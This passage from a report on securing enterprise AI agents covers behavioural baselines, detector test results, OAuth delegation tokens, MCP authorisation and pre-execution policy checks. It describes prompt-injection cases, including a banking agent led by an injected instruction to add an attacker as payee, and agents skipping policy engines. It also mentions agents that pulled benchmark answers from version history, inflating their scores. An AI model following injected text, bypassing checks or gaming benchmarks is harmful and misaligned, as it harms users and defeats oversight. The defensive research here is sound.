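Separate baselines for Dana and the agent catch the intruder and, once the agent has a history, prevent the false alarm. A more sophisticated model of the mixed account could flag a total of 240 as unusual, because it lies between two clusters of ordinary days. But it would still miss the intruder on a day when the agent was running, when the total would be 4,240.

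Separation doesn't help if the theft goes through the agent. Suppose a hidden instruction in a document leads the agent to read 200 extra records. If the agent's own baseline is 4,000 records a day, with a standard deviation of 400, the extra 200 are within its normal variation. The company needs a narrower baseline, for example one for each kind of data. If the agent normally opens about five records with bank details a day and the extra 200 all contain them, the increase is easy to see.

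Canale found the same remedy effective in the simulation. Every method that stayed within ten false alarms a day missed bulk copying that appeared in only one log. A baseline for each account, table and hour of the day found 29 of the 39 missed cases without adding any false alarms. He designed it after seeing which attacks the other methods had missed, so it might do less well on new kinds of theft.

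All of this assumes that the software can distinguish Dana's reads from the agent's. In the earlier example, it can do so in the file store and mail logs, but not in the finance database. On laptops, it first has to recognise the agent, which is subject to the limits that Canale and Soulis found.

### Agents with little history, and agents that change

Many agents exist only for one task, and an agent that runs for an afternoon never completes a 14-day learning period. Exabeam acknowledges this gap in any method that relies on past behaviour. Rules that need no history, such as those for known injection phrases, still apply. A company could also pool the history of all agents it starts from the same template, but the usual range would then have to cover every task they perform and could hide a theft, as Dana's mixed baseline did.

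*Hodoscope* (2026) instead compares groups of runs with each other. If the same model behaves oddly in one set of tasks but not in others, the comparison shows the difference without anyone having to describe misconduct in advance. The method exposed a flaw in Commit0, a programming benchmark, that let agents recover the answers from a project's version history and inflated five models' scores. A company could use this method on short-lived agents if it runs enough of them on comparable work.

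Long-lived agents can lack a usable history too. In one of Exabeam's examples, one agent appears as "API_KEY_12345" in a code repository, as "svc-agent-bot" in a database and under an email address in the mail system, so the software builds three baselines that each contain only part of the agent's work. The company says that linking such credentials to one agent is still in research and development. Canale measured a similar problem with people. When he removed the inventory that linked employees to their devices, each person became two entities with half the evidence each, and false alarms rose by 64%.

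A baseline can also become outdated as soon as an agent's model or settings change. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 recorded runs of coding agents. On the same 110 tasks with the same surrounding software, GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per task and the later GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest level they tested increased its average from 24.2 to 43.4. An administrator who changed that setting across a company could trigger volume alerts for every agent.

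A team can store the model version and settings with each baseline and rebuild the baseline when either changes. With a 14-day learning period, the rules that depend on the baseline would produce no alerts for two weeks after each change. The team also has to know about the change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that gave opposite results in May and June 2026 on the same named version of GPT-4o, and attributes the difference to an unannounced update. This is a single case, and the model was acting as an evaluator, not an agent.

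As long as its version stays the same, an agent behaves distinctively enough to make a baseline worthwhile. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised the runs of each of 111 agents in a profile of eight numbers, such as the share of actions spent reading files. They left out the total number of actions and the names of the tools. They then matched profiles from one half of the code repositories with profiles from the other half. The closest match was the right agent 85.1% of the time, against 0.9% by chance, though the agents had not all worked on the same mix of tasks, which may have made matching easier. The result suggests that a security team could notice that a different model had taken over an agent's work, but not from a single session, because each profile drew on many runs.

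Finally, the same request can lead to different actions. Exabeam says that two runs of one workflow "may produce completely different sequences of actions". In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models, since superseded, ten times each on 19 tasks and scored how consistent the runs were, with 1 meaning identical. The order of tools scored 0.87, and the values the agent passed to each tool scored 0.69. For vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the score for these values fell to 0.52.

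Completely different sequences were therefore uncommon in these tests, although most of the tasks needed only a few calls. Abichandani (2026) notes in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that such differences compound over time, so longer tasks probably vary more. For short, well-specified tasks, the order of tools looks like the steadier feature.

### Tests on recorded agent sessions

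The steadier feature may carry less evidence of an attack. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on two public collections of agent sessions, RAS-Eval (605 benign and 3,797 attacked) and ATBench (502 benign and 497 attacked). Zavrak measured performance on RAS-Eval by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random benign one, where 0.5 is guessing. A detector that used tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments reached 0.64. One that used the text of arguments and responses reached 0.917, and a different type of classifier raised this to 0.975.

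The text helped so much because most RAS-Eval attacks changed what the tools received or returned but not which tools the agent used. When an attack changed only the arguments, the detector caught 37% of cases. Arguments also varied more than anything else between harmless runs in Yagubyan's tests, so a changed file path may be an attack or ordinary variation. To use the text, a company must also record it, including any confidential material the agent handles.

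Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, asked how well detectors of hijacked agents would perform when attacks are rare. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They ran tests on 12,536 synthetic sessions from *AgentDrift* (2026), which cover email, banking, web, coding and medical agents. In one session, a banking agent looks up loan fees, finds an injected instruction in the result, and adds a new payee for the attacker. The collection also includes failed attacks, so a detector can't score well simply by spotting injected text.

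Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, a collection of runs by commercial models. AlignmentCheck is a ready-made monitor that uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the agent is pursuing some other goal.

| Test | Attacks or anomalies detected | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alerts that would be real if 2% of sessions were attacked |
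|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, hospital triage agent | 96% | about 3% | 37% |
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | 93% | 7% | 21% |
| Zavrak, ATBench | 61% | 21% | 6% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, tool counts and general behaviour | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, order of tools and general behaviour | 68% | 5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 4% | 32% |

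The last column is calculated from the two before it, using the same base-rate arithmetic that applies to endpoint alerts. The detector in the fourth row would raise about 12 false alerts for each true one, despite a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879. If one session in a thousand were attacked, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real. The 3% in the first row is inferred from the precision, recall and accuracy that Liu and colleagues report.

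The results in these rows can't be used to rank the detectors because the sessions differ in difficulty. Liu and colleagues used 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces for each of two agents with orderly workflows, which suit their detector because it relies on order. In a red-team exercise at a technology company, the detector found 132 of 140 manipulated sequences, but that agent also had an orderly workflow, with five fixed stages, and they give no false-alarm rate. Zavrak's detectors and the trained detectors from Abbasi and colleagues are not strictly baselines of normal behaviour because they learned from labelled attacks, which few companies have.

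New tools can also cause false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, the detector in the fourth row flagged 66% of harmless sessions instead of 19%. Training the detectors with some tool names missing reduced the problem. None of the detectors they trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing in a different environment, AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, which they did not train on either collection, ranked the AgentDojo sessions well, with an AUROC of 0.93. This favours a monitor that compares actions with the user's request over one that relies on patterns from another company's agents.

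None of these studies tracked a real company's agents for months, as would be done to build a commercial baseline. Exabeam's white paper illustrates the company's product with scenarios and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It labels the scenario about a compromised code-review agent as partly a future capability.

### The five questions after a behavioural alert

How much an investigator learns from an alert depends on the type of agent. For a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Exabeam can import conversation logs that include the user's email address and what they typed. Google's Gemini Enterprise does not consistently supply the user's identity. An agent with its own account in the company's identity system is the easiest to trace, because its actions and permissions appear under one name unless it also uses other credentials.

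It is hardest to build a record of normal behaviour for agents that borrow several credentials. Some logs contain an identifier such as "anthropic+claude", which shows the product but not which of the company's agents acted. If the identifier is missing, analysts compare times and patterns of activity by hand. They can usually establish what each credential did and under what authority, but often not who requested it. The content that prompted the action is available only if someone recorded it. Exabeam is developing software that would capture prompts and tool calls from custom agents.

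### A new discipline or faster insider-risk work

Vendors and commentators disagree about whether this is a new discipline. Exabeam predicts that oversight of agents will become a core category of security, alongside identity and cloud security, according to SiliconANGLE. Exabeam sells products in that category, but the argument has independent support. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that governments defined insider risk, and built programmes around their definitions, when only humans could be insiders. An AI model that pursues goals its operators did not intend could do similar damage and fall outside those programmes.

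The best argument for a new discipline is that insider investigations depend on things an agent lacks. Investigators look for a motive, interview the employee and consider her past conduct. With an agent, the cause may be an overnight change of model or a sentence that a stranger wrote in a document, and skill at investigating people helps little with either.

*Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* (Hale, 2026) takes the other side, arguing that security teams need only reframe what they already know, while giving agents their own identities, controls and accountability. Hunt makes the practical argument that security teams already know someone with valid permissions can behave suspiciously, and already have procedures for connecting evidence and escalating a case. If an incident began with an employee's stolen password and continued through her agent, a separate team for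 agents would see only the agent's part of it.

An article in ITWeb, a South African technology publication, goes further, describing an agent's risk as "a direct function of the humans behind them". That is too strong, because a hidden instruction may come from someone with no connection to the company.

Exabeam recommends registering agents as users wherever possible, because its existing models then work without modification. The problems Exabeam has not solved, such as linking an agent's credentials and capturing its prompts, concern the data that go into the models. Security teams can therefore keep their scoring and investigation methods, but they need new records and some new features.

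Existing practice may have to change most in how quickly it responds. Because agents can do damage so quickly, ITWeb recommends that automated controls stop an action first and alert an analyst afterwards. If the detector that raises 12 false alerts for each true one triggered these controls, they would interrupt 12 legitimate sessions for every hijacked agent they stopped. Hunt would keep human approval available for interventions that could have serious consequences.

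## Access tokens that name both the user and the agent

A security team can build a baseline for Dana's agent only if the logs distinguish its actions from hers. Services usually log the name in the access token sent with each request, so if the token identifies only Dana, the log entry does too. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, has a project on giving agents their own identities and permissions. Most of the standards it is considering are older than today's agents, and an extension to one of them already describes tokens that name two parties.

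### The questions in NIST's concept paper

The project began with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, on which NIST took comments from 5 February to 2 April 2026. The paper lists five areas of interest:

- identification, so that access systems can tell agents from people
- authorisation, meaning how a company grants rights to agents and enforces the limits
- access delegation, which links an agent to a particular user and keeps somebody accountable
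- logging, which links each action to the agent that took it
- data flows, meaning where the agent's prompts and other inputs came from

Booth and colleagues ask how to handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and how to tie the agent's identity to a person's so that human approvals are meaningful. They also ask about least privilege, the rule that a principal gets only the permissions its task needs. This rule is hard to apply if nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions the agent will need to take.

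The paper limits the project to agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, such as a customer's shopping agent. This makes the problem much easier because a single company can register every agent, run the server that issues tokens and decide which tokens its own services accept.

### How OAuth issues a token

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without giving it her password. It involves the user, the program (called the client), the service that holds the data, and an authorisation server, which signs users in and issues tokens. Dana's agent could get access to her files in five steps:

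1. The agent sends Dana's browser to the authorisation server with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes.
2. Dana signs in and approves the list.
3. The server sends a one-time code back to the agent through the browser.
4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The agent attaches the token to each request. The file store checks that the token is genuine and current, that it is meant for the file store, and that it covers the operation.

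Dana can later cancel the agent's access without changing her password. NIST reported in August 2026 that people commonly gave agents their own passwords and other credentials instead. A user who does this has to change those credentials to cut off the agent, and has no record that the agent was involved.

An ordinary OAuth token identifies Dana and may also contain a client ID, the software's registered identifier. The client ID helps only a little in telling which agent is acting, because it can stand for a whole product, and Dana's colleagues may use that product to run dozens of different agents.

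### Exchanging two tokens for one

In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, published an extension that can identify the agent itself. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade the tokens it has for a new one. Engineers usually call the standard RFC 8693.

The agent sends the authorisation server two tokens. The subject token represents Dana, and the actor token represents the agent. The agent also states which service it wants to use and which scopes it needs. The server checks both tokens, applies the company's policy, and returns a new token. Decoded, its main fields might look like this:

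```
{
  "sub":   "dana",
  "act":   { "sub": "invoice-agent-07" },
  "aud":   "file-store",
  "scope": "contracts.read",
  "exp":   1793610600
}
```

The subject, "sub", is the person whose authority the agent is using. The actor, "act", is the agent. The audience, "aud", is the only service that should accept the token, and the scope lets the holder read contracts but not change them. The expiry time, "exp", is 9:10 a.m. UTC on 2 November 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970. The server normally signs the token, so the agent can't add a scope or remove its own name without invalidating the signature.

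Dana's subject token can also contain a "may_act" field, which names the party that may act for her. If it names invoice-agent-07, the authorisation server can refuse a request from any other agent that has obtained her token. None of these fields stops a thief from using a copy of the finished token. To prevent this, NIST recommends an additional protocol that ties a token to a cryptographic key, so that a copy is useless without the key.

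An impersonation token would have the same fields except for "act", so it would identify only Dana to the file store. Jones and colleagues explain that a request with only a subject token can never produce delegation. A request that also includes an actor token may not produce it either, because the authorisation server decides whether to include the actor. A company that buys a product with support for RFC 8693 should therefore decode a few of the tokens the product issues and check for the "act" field.

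Impersonation can be safer than delegation. A server can limit an impersonation token to one service, a few minutes or a single use, and such a token does less damage if stolen than a delegation token with full access to a mailbox. Impersonation may also be the only option for an old service that can't process the actor field. Its main disadvantage is that it makes it harder for an investigator to determine later who acted.

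### Where three sets of permissions overlap

Once a token names both parties, the company can base the agent's permissions on both. A careful policy allows only what the user may do, the agent may do and the task needs:

effective permission = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's needs

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions found in both sets remain. For Dana's request to chase three overdue invoices, the sets might look like this:

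| Operation | Dana may | Agent may | Task needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Search and send mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the sales team's customer notes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Edit contracts | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Approve payments | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read salaries | No | Yes | No | Refused |

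Dana has five of these permissions and the agent has six, because it also works for the sales and HR teams. Only three permissions are in all three sets. The sales notes might have helped the agent find the right contact, but Dana isn't allowed to see them, so the agent has to work without them or ask someone who is allowed to.

If the agent impersonated Dana with all her rights, it could approve payments. If it used all its own rights, Dana could ask it for her manager's salary and get an answer. Security engineers call the agent in the second case a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its greater rights for someone who lacks them.

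RFC 8693 provides fields for expressing this policy but does not require it. Jones and colleagues leave it to the authorisation server to decide what to grant. They warn that a request covering several services and several scopes asks for every scope at every service. Suppose the agent requests one token for "read" and "send" in the finance system, the file store and the mail system. The request covers six rights, but the agent needs only four: reading in all three systems and sending in one. One of the two extra rights might let it send contracts to outsiders straight from the file store. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

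The task column is the hardest to fill in, because the authorisation server receives a list of scopes, not Dana's sentence about invoices. If the agent compiles the list, a hidden instruction in an email could lead it to request more than the task needs. If an administrator compiles it in advance, the list has to cover everything the agent might reasonably need, including on unusual days. A company can also start with a short list and ask the user to approve additions, but NIST warns that people who get too many such requests start to click "allow" without reading them.

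Even a correct list of scopes is a coarse limit. The agent needs permission to send mail, and that permission also covers the fourth message, in which it sent the list of open invoices to a stranger. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows much more detailed permissions, such as permission to email three named customers. The company would still have to check each message's recipient before the agent sends it.

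### Chains of agents

Agents can also hand work to other agents. Suppose Dana's agent asks a contract agent to look up the payment terms, and the contract agent calls the file store. The contract agent exchanges the token it received for a new one with two actors in it:

```
"sub": "dana",
"act": {
  "sub": "contract-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-07" }
}
```

The outermost actor made the current request. The earliest actor is the most deeply nested, so anyone reading the token can trace the work back to Dana.

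Jones and colleagues require the file store to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to grant access. Earlier actors are "informational only".

This rule can prevent a company from enforcing a sensible policy. Suppose a company is worried about prompt injection and decides that no agent that reads outside email should be able to obtain salaries. Its invoice agent, which reads outside email, asks a reporting agent for figures, and the reporting agent asks a payroll agent, which may read salaries. The payroll system receives a token that lists the invoice agent two levels below the current actor, but the standard requires the system to ignore the invoice agent's involvement.

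The company can avoid the problem by narrowing the scope earlier. When the reporting agent asks for its token, the token it presents still lists the invoice agent as the current actor. The authorisation server can therefore take the invoice agent into account and exclude salaries from the new token. This works only if the payroll agent's token keeps the same limit, which RFC 8693 doesn't guarantee. According to NIST, work on a newer specification called Transaction Tokens is addressing how to carry such limits along a chain so that permissions shrink at each handover.

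### What the log then contains

If the file store copies the token's fields into its log, the entry for one of the three contracts could answer most of an investigator's questions:

| Question | Entry in the file store's log |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | Dana |
| Which agent acted? | invoice-agent-07 |
| Under what authority? | Dana's, limited to reading contracts until 9:10 |
| What did it do? | Opened one contract at 9:06 |
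| What content prompted it? | No entry |

This is much better than an entry with only Dana's name. The subject field shows whose authority the agent used, but it does not prove that Dana typed the request.

The file store also has to log the actor. If a service checks a token correctly but logs only the subject, the agent's name is lost when the token expires. Privacy rules may reduce the detail further. Jones and colleagues recommend putting as little personal data in tokens as possible, and sometimes identifying the user only by a pseudonym, which an investigator would then have to look up.

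Token exchange could also improve the finance database's log, which previously identified only the web application's shared account. In the main example Jones and colleagues give, a web service exchanges a caller's token for one it can use with the system behind it. If the finance application did this and also supplied its own actor token, the database could record Dana as the subject, the application as the current actor and the agent as an earlier one. Many databases would need new software to accept such tokens.

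The investigator still has to join entries from several systems. *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance on running agents, recommends that agents pass a shared identifier with their messages so that the investigator can reconstruct which agent called which.

### Separate identities for agents

AWS asks companies to give an agent its own identity, which no person uses, and to grant that identity only the permissions the agent's own work requires. It warns that passing the user's identity from system to system "isn't enough".

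Delegation under RFC 8693 already requires the agent to have an identity, because without one it has no actor token to present. Booth and colleagues are considering two existing standards for this purpose. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity that it can prove to other programs. SCIM automates creating, updating and removing accounts across systems, so a company could use it to remove a retired agent from all of them.

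AWS is mainly concerned about misconfigured agents. In Amazon's cloud, a program can take on a role, which is a set of permissions, and can sometimes switch from one role to another. If an agent can switch to an employee's role, it gains all her permissions and the log no longer identifies it as an agent. AWS therefore recommends labelling every agent role and setting an organisation-wide rule that stops anything with that label from taking on a human role. This rule still applies if an administrator makes a mistake with one agent's permissions.

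AWS also advises against sharing one service account among several agents, because the log can't show which of them acted. The labels only partly solve this, since they appear mainly in records of administrative operations. For other records, AWS tells analysts to search for the agent's role name, which works only if the company has named its roles consistently. AWS suggests one role for each type of agent, so a company that runs forty copies of the same agent needs another identifier to tell them apart.

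Giving an agent its own identity and passing on the user's identity solve different problems. An agent with autonomous access needs only its own identity. Dana's assistant needs both, because the company couldn't limit it to what Dana may see if it had only its own. In the AWS design for this case, the agent presents the user's token to Amazon's identity service and receives one that identifies both the user and the agent. The agent never takes on a role in the user's name.

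However, tokens that name both the user and the agent don't all use the same fields for them. AWS also describes a custom method using Cognito, its sign-in service, in which the agent is the subject and the user appears in a field called "onBehalfOf". Under RFC 8693, the user is the subject and the agent is the actor. A log tool written for that standard would therefore list the agent as the user and find no actor. More seriously, a service that checks only the subject's permissions would apply the agent's permissions where the company expected it to apply Dana's.

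*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common layout for these tokens to the IETF. McGuinness argues that existing standards supply the parts but no consistent way to combine them across different kinds of token. In his layout, the client ID identifies the registered software, the subject identifies whoever gave the authority, and the actor identifies whoever is using it. Another field gives the actor's type, so that a service could treat agents differently from ordinary programs. The proposal is one person's draft, not a standard. The April version was due to expire on 1 November 2026, because IETF drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them.

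### Agents that connect through the Model Context Protocol

Many agents now connect to external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for finding and calling them. Anthropic created MCP and donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. An MCP server offers tools, such as a search of a company's contracts, and an MCP client calls them for the agent.

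The current MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, notes that authorisation is optional in MCP. For servers that use it, Model Context Protocol (2026) requires OAuth 2.1, a draft that consolidates OAuth's rules. The client must name the server it wants to use when it requests a token, and the server must check that the token was meant for it. mcp.directory's *OAuth 2.1 for Remote MCP Servers* (2026) adds that a server may not pass that token on to other services. Without these rules, a careless or malicious tool server could use Dana's token to open her mailbox. A server that needs data from elsewhere must obtain a different token, for example through token exchange.

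The July version also changed how clients identify themselves. The specification still permits the older method, in which an unknown client registers automatically with an authorisation server. The preferred method now uses a web address as the client's identifier, and anyone can read a description of the client at that address.

Practice has lagged well behind the rules. *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28*, a company announcement from Mittelstand Cafe, summarises a May 2026 study in which Fudan University researchers found 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet. About 41% of them let anyone use their tools without signing in. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Automatic registration was at fault in 96.6% of the tested servers, which helps explain why the July version of the specification discourages it. The study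 covered only servers that outsiders could reach, so companies' internal servers may be better or worse.

At large companies, an employee who connects an agent to ten servers may have to approve ten requests. An MCP extension that the protocol's maintainers declared stable in June 2026 moves this decision to the company. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) explains that administrators choose which servers each employee can use, and the employee gets access to them through a single sign-in. This should reduce the habit of clicking "allow", but it also means Dana may not know which tools her agent can reach.

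MCP also lets a client ask for more permissions partway through a task. Agentic AI Foundation says the client should then keep the scopes it requested before. This lets the agent finish what it started, but its permissions can only grow during the job. An agent that needed to edit one contract at 9:15 may still be able to edit contracts at noon, after it has gone back to writing reminders.

None of this necessarily identifies the calling agent to the server. The OAuth client in MCP can be either the agent or the application that hosts it, and one application may host many agents. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity among the priorities for the next releases.

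### NIST's project after the comments

The concept paper drew about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). NIST has since published a summary of them. Galluzzo said that respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, and that more of them favoured extensions. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar view from a separate NIST consultation on agent security, in which most respondents thought the fundamental principles of security still applied but would need adapting.

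In October, NIST published ten principles for agent identity in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable party that investigators can trace to whoever launched it. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, so a persuasive document can change the agent's plans but not its permissions. NIST regards several of these measures, including delegation and least privilege, as necessary together to stop a confused deputy.

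The project is still at an early stage. In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* listed its status as "Soliciting Comments", with feedback now accepted at any time. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, because a September executive order told federal agencies to use that term for AI.) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) describes a planned demonstration project. NIST intends to build working examples with commercial products and then publish a guide to them.

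NIST has also widened the scope to consumer uses. This brings back part of the problem that the concept paper set aside, because a bank or shop can't register its customers' agents or control how they sign in. If a customer has given an agent her password, the bank may not be able to tell that an agent is using her account. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. Three situations show where they fall short even for a company's own agents.

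### Jobs that outlive the user's session

Suppose Dana tells her agent to remind one customer every morning until it pays, which takes six weeks. Dana's sign-in expires on the first evening, so the agent no longer has a current token from her to exchange. OAuth usually handles this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program can use to get new access tokens. Jones and colleagues expect servers not to issue one in most exchanges, but allow it for work that continues when the user is absent. The July version of MCP also explains how clients can request refresh tokens.

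In the third week Dana moves to the HR department and loses her access to customer accounts. Jones and colleagues say that a token exchange does not tightly link the old token to the new one, and that whether cancelling the old token also cancels the new one depends on the system. If the authorisation server checks only that the refresh token is valid, the agent keeps writing to customers with rights Dana no longer has, and the log still lists her as the person who asked.

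The company can prevent this by checking Dana's current permissions each time the agent renews its token. If tokens last five minutes, a change in her job would take effect within that time. But the reminders would then stop, even though nobody had decided to stop them. To keep them going, someone in accounts has to take over the task, or the company has to move it to the agent's own identity and name a person responsible for it.

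An agent on a long job may also need a new permission when the person who assigned the job isn't there. SpruceID, a digital identity company, suggested to NIST that the permission request should contain everything an approver needs to understand it out of context. A colleague who had never heard of the original task could then approve it.

### Agents that serve many users

An agent in a finance team's chat channel may take requests from six people. If the requests are separate, the agent can obtain a token for each person. AWS describes a store that keeps these tokens apart, so the agent can't use one person's token while working for another.

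Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for more than one principal within a single task, but a token under RFC 8693 has only one subject. Suppose Dana and her colleague Omar ask the agent for a joint report. If the agent can use everything either of them can see, the report could show Dana figures that only Omar should have. If it can use only what both can see, it may not have enough material.

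Separate tokens also don't control what the agent remembers. The agent might read a confidential contract for Dana in the morning and use the details in an answer to Omar in the afternoon. The file store correctly checked Dana's permission when the agent opened the contract, but it isn't involved when the agent answers Omar.

Booth and colleagues also ask how to determine whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. For example, a manager may be allowed to see each department's headcount and total pay. If a department has only one employee, an agent that combines the two figures discloses that person's salary, even though the manager was allowed to see both figures.

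### Chains across companies

Now suppose Dana's agent asks a customer's agent why an invoice is unpaid, and the customer's agent has to look in its own company's payment system. That system has no record of invoice-agent-07 and no basis for accepting tokens from Dana's employer. RFC 8693 lets a token identify both an actor and the organisation that vouches for it, but leaves the two companies to decide whether to trust each other. The customer also can't check how carefully Dana's employer identifies its agents or whether it cancels their access when it should.

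The record of earlier actors is weaker here too. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending or checking the chain across successive exchanges. One authorisation server might keep the whole history while the next keeps only the current actor. A customer's investigator who found a single agent in the token couldn't tell whether it had acted alone.

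Their draft, which expires on 17 December 2026 unless they renew it, defines six ways of handling the chain. Some disclose every actor, some only a selection, and some just the current one. Some also add a way to verify the chain instead of relying on what each party declares. Companies need the choice because a full chain shows outsiders which agents a company runs and how it divides work among them. Dana's employer might reasonably want to hide that information from a customer, but the customer may need it to find out which agent sent a fraudulent request.

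## Checking each action against policy before it runs

A token that lets Dana's agent send reminders also lets it mail the invoice list to a stranger, so several designs from 2026 add a check when the agent calls a tool. Software compares each action with written rules, and the tool runs only if the rules allow it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the whole field's priorities.

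### From a tool call to a decision

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes the Open Agent Passport, an open specification for checking each action against policy before it runs. The passport is a signed file that lists which kinds of action an agent may take and within what limits. Uchibeke founded APort, which develops the software.

Suppose Dana's company also has a support agent that may refund customers up to $50 without asking anyone. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and the agent decides to refund $38. The check has five steps:

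1. The software that runs the agent pauses the call and sends it to a policy engine, a separate program that uses no language model.
2. The engine puts the call into a standard form, with the same field names and units every time.
3. It compares the agent's identity, the arguments of the call and the context with the policy.
4. It allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person.
5. It signs and stores a record of the decision.

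The identity can come from the passport or from a token that names both the user and the agent. The policy could be as short as this:

```
action:           refund
required fields:  order, amount, currency, reason
refuse if:        currency is not USD
refuse if:        reason is not damaged, late or duplicate
ask a person if:  amount > 50
otherwise:        allow
```

The $38 refund passes every rule, but a $400 refund would go to a person for review. It would still go to a person if the customer convinced the agent that a manager had already approved it, because the conversation isn't part of the policy engine's input. The engine only compares the fields in the call with limits and lists, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

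Uchibeke's engine also blocks a call when something is missing, such as a valid passport, a policy for that kind of action or a required field. Engineers call this failing closed. As a result, the support agent can't issue any refunds while the policy engine is down.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) focuses more on the standard form. One agent may ask to "deploy" a service to "prod" and another to "release" it to "production". A rule that mentions only "production" would miss the first request. Faramesh converts both requests to the same text and computes a short fingerprint of it. If the engine allows the action, it issues a permit with that fingerprint, and the tool rejects any call without a matching permit.

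The permit protects against an agent that bypasses the check. Uchibeke relies on the agent's software to consult the engine before every call. A support agent that can also run commands might contact the payment service directly, without going through the engine. Under Faramesh, the payment service itself would reject the call. In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 direct calls succeeded. However, this works only for tools that check permits, so the company has to adapt every tool that can do harm. As the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes, the location of the check determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block.

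*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes checking an agent's work at more points than the call. One component makes each decision, and the company's existing network, identity, endpoint and data controls carry it out. The component and these four types of control are the five planes. The component can step in at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the audit record is written.

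A policy check can do more than allow or refuse an action. It can also pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the call, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back earlier steps. Narrowing permissions might mean that an agent summarising one email thread gets access to that thread instead of the whole mailbox. Rolling back is the hardest of these to provide because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

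| | Open Agent Passport (Uchibeke) | Faramesh (Fatmi) | Five-plane design (Tallam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Each call alone | Each call, plus stored totals and other state | Plans, calls and the session so far |
| Asking a person | Specified but not built | Yes, followed by a fresh check | Yes |
| Protection against skipping the check | The agent's software must call the engine | Tools reject calls without a permit | The agent's software must provide the seven points |
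| Tests | Public contest | Synthetic calls on one workstation | Synthetic cases with a simulated agent |
| Typical decision time | 53 milliseconds | 2.2 milliseconds | 5 to 15 microseconds |

The times in the last row measure different things. Uchibeke's covers a cloud service but not the network trip to it, while Tallam's covers only the core calculation. All three are short compared with the time the tools take to run, which Uchibeke estimates at 200 milliseconds to several seconds.

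Faramesh evaluates a call again after a person approves it, which helps when something has changed in the meantime. By the time a manager approves the $400 refund, for example, a colleague may have already refunded the same order by hand. The engine treats the approval as one more fact and can take the earlier refund into account before deciding whether to release the money.

### A contest to rob a banking agent

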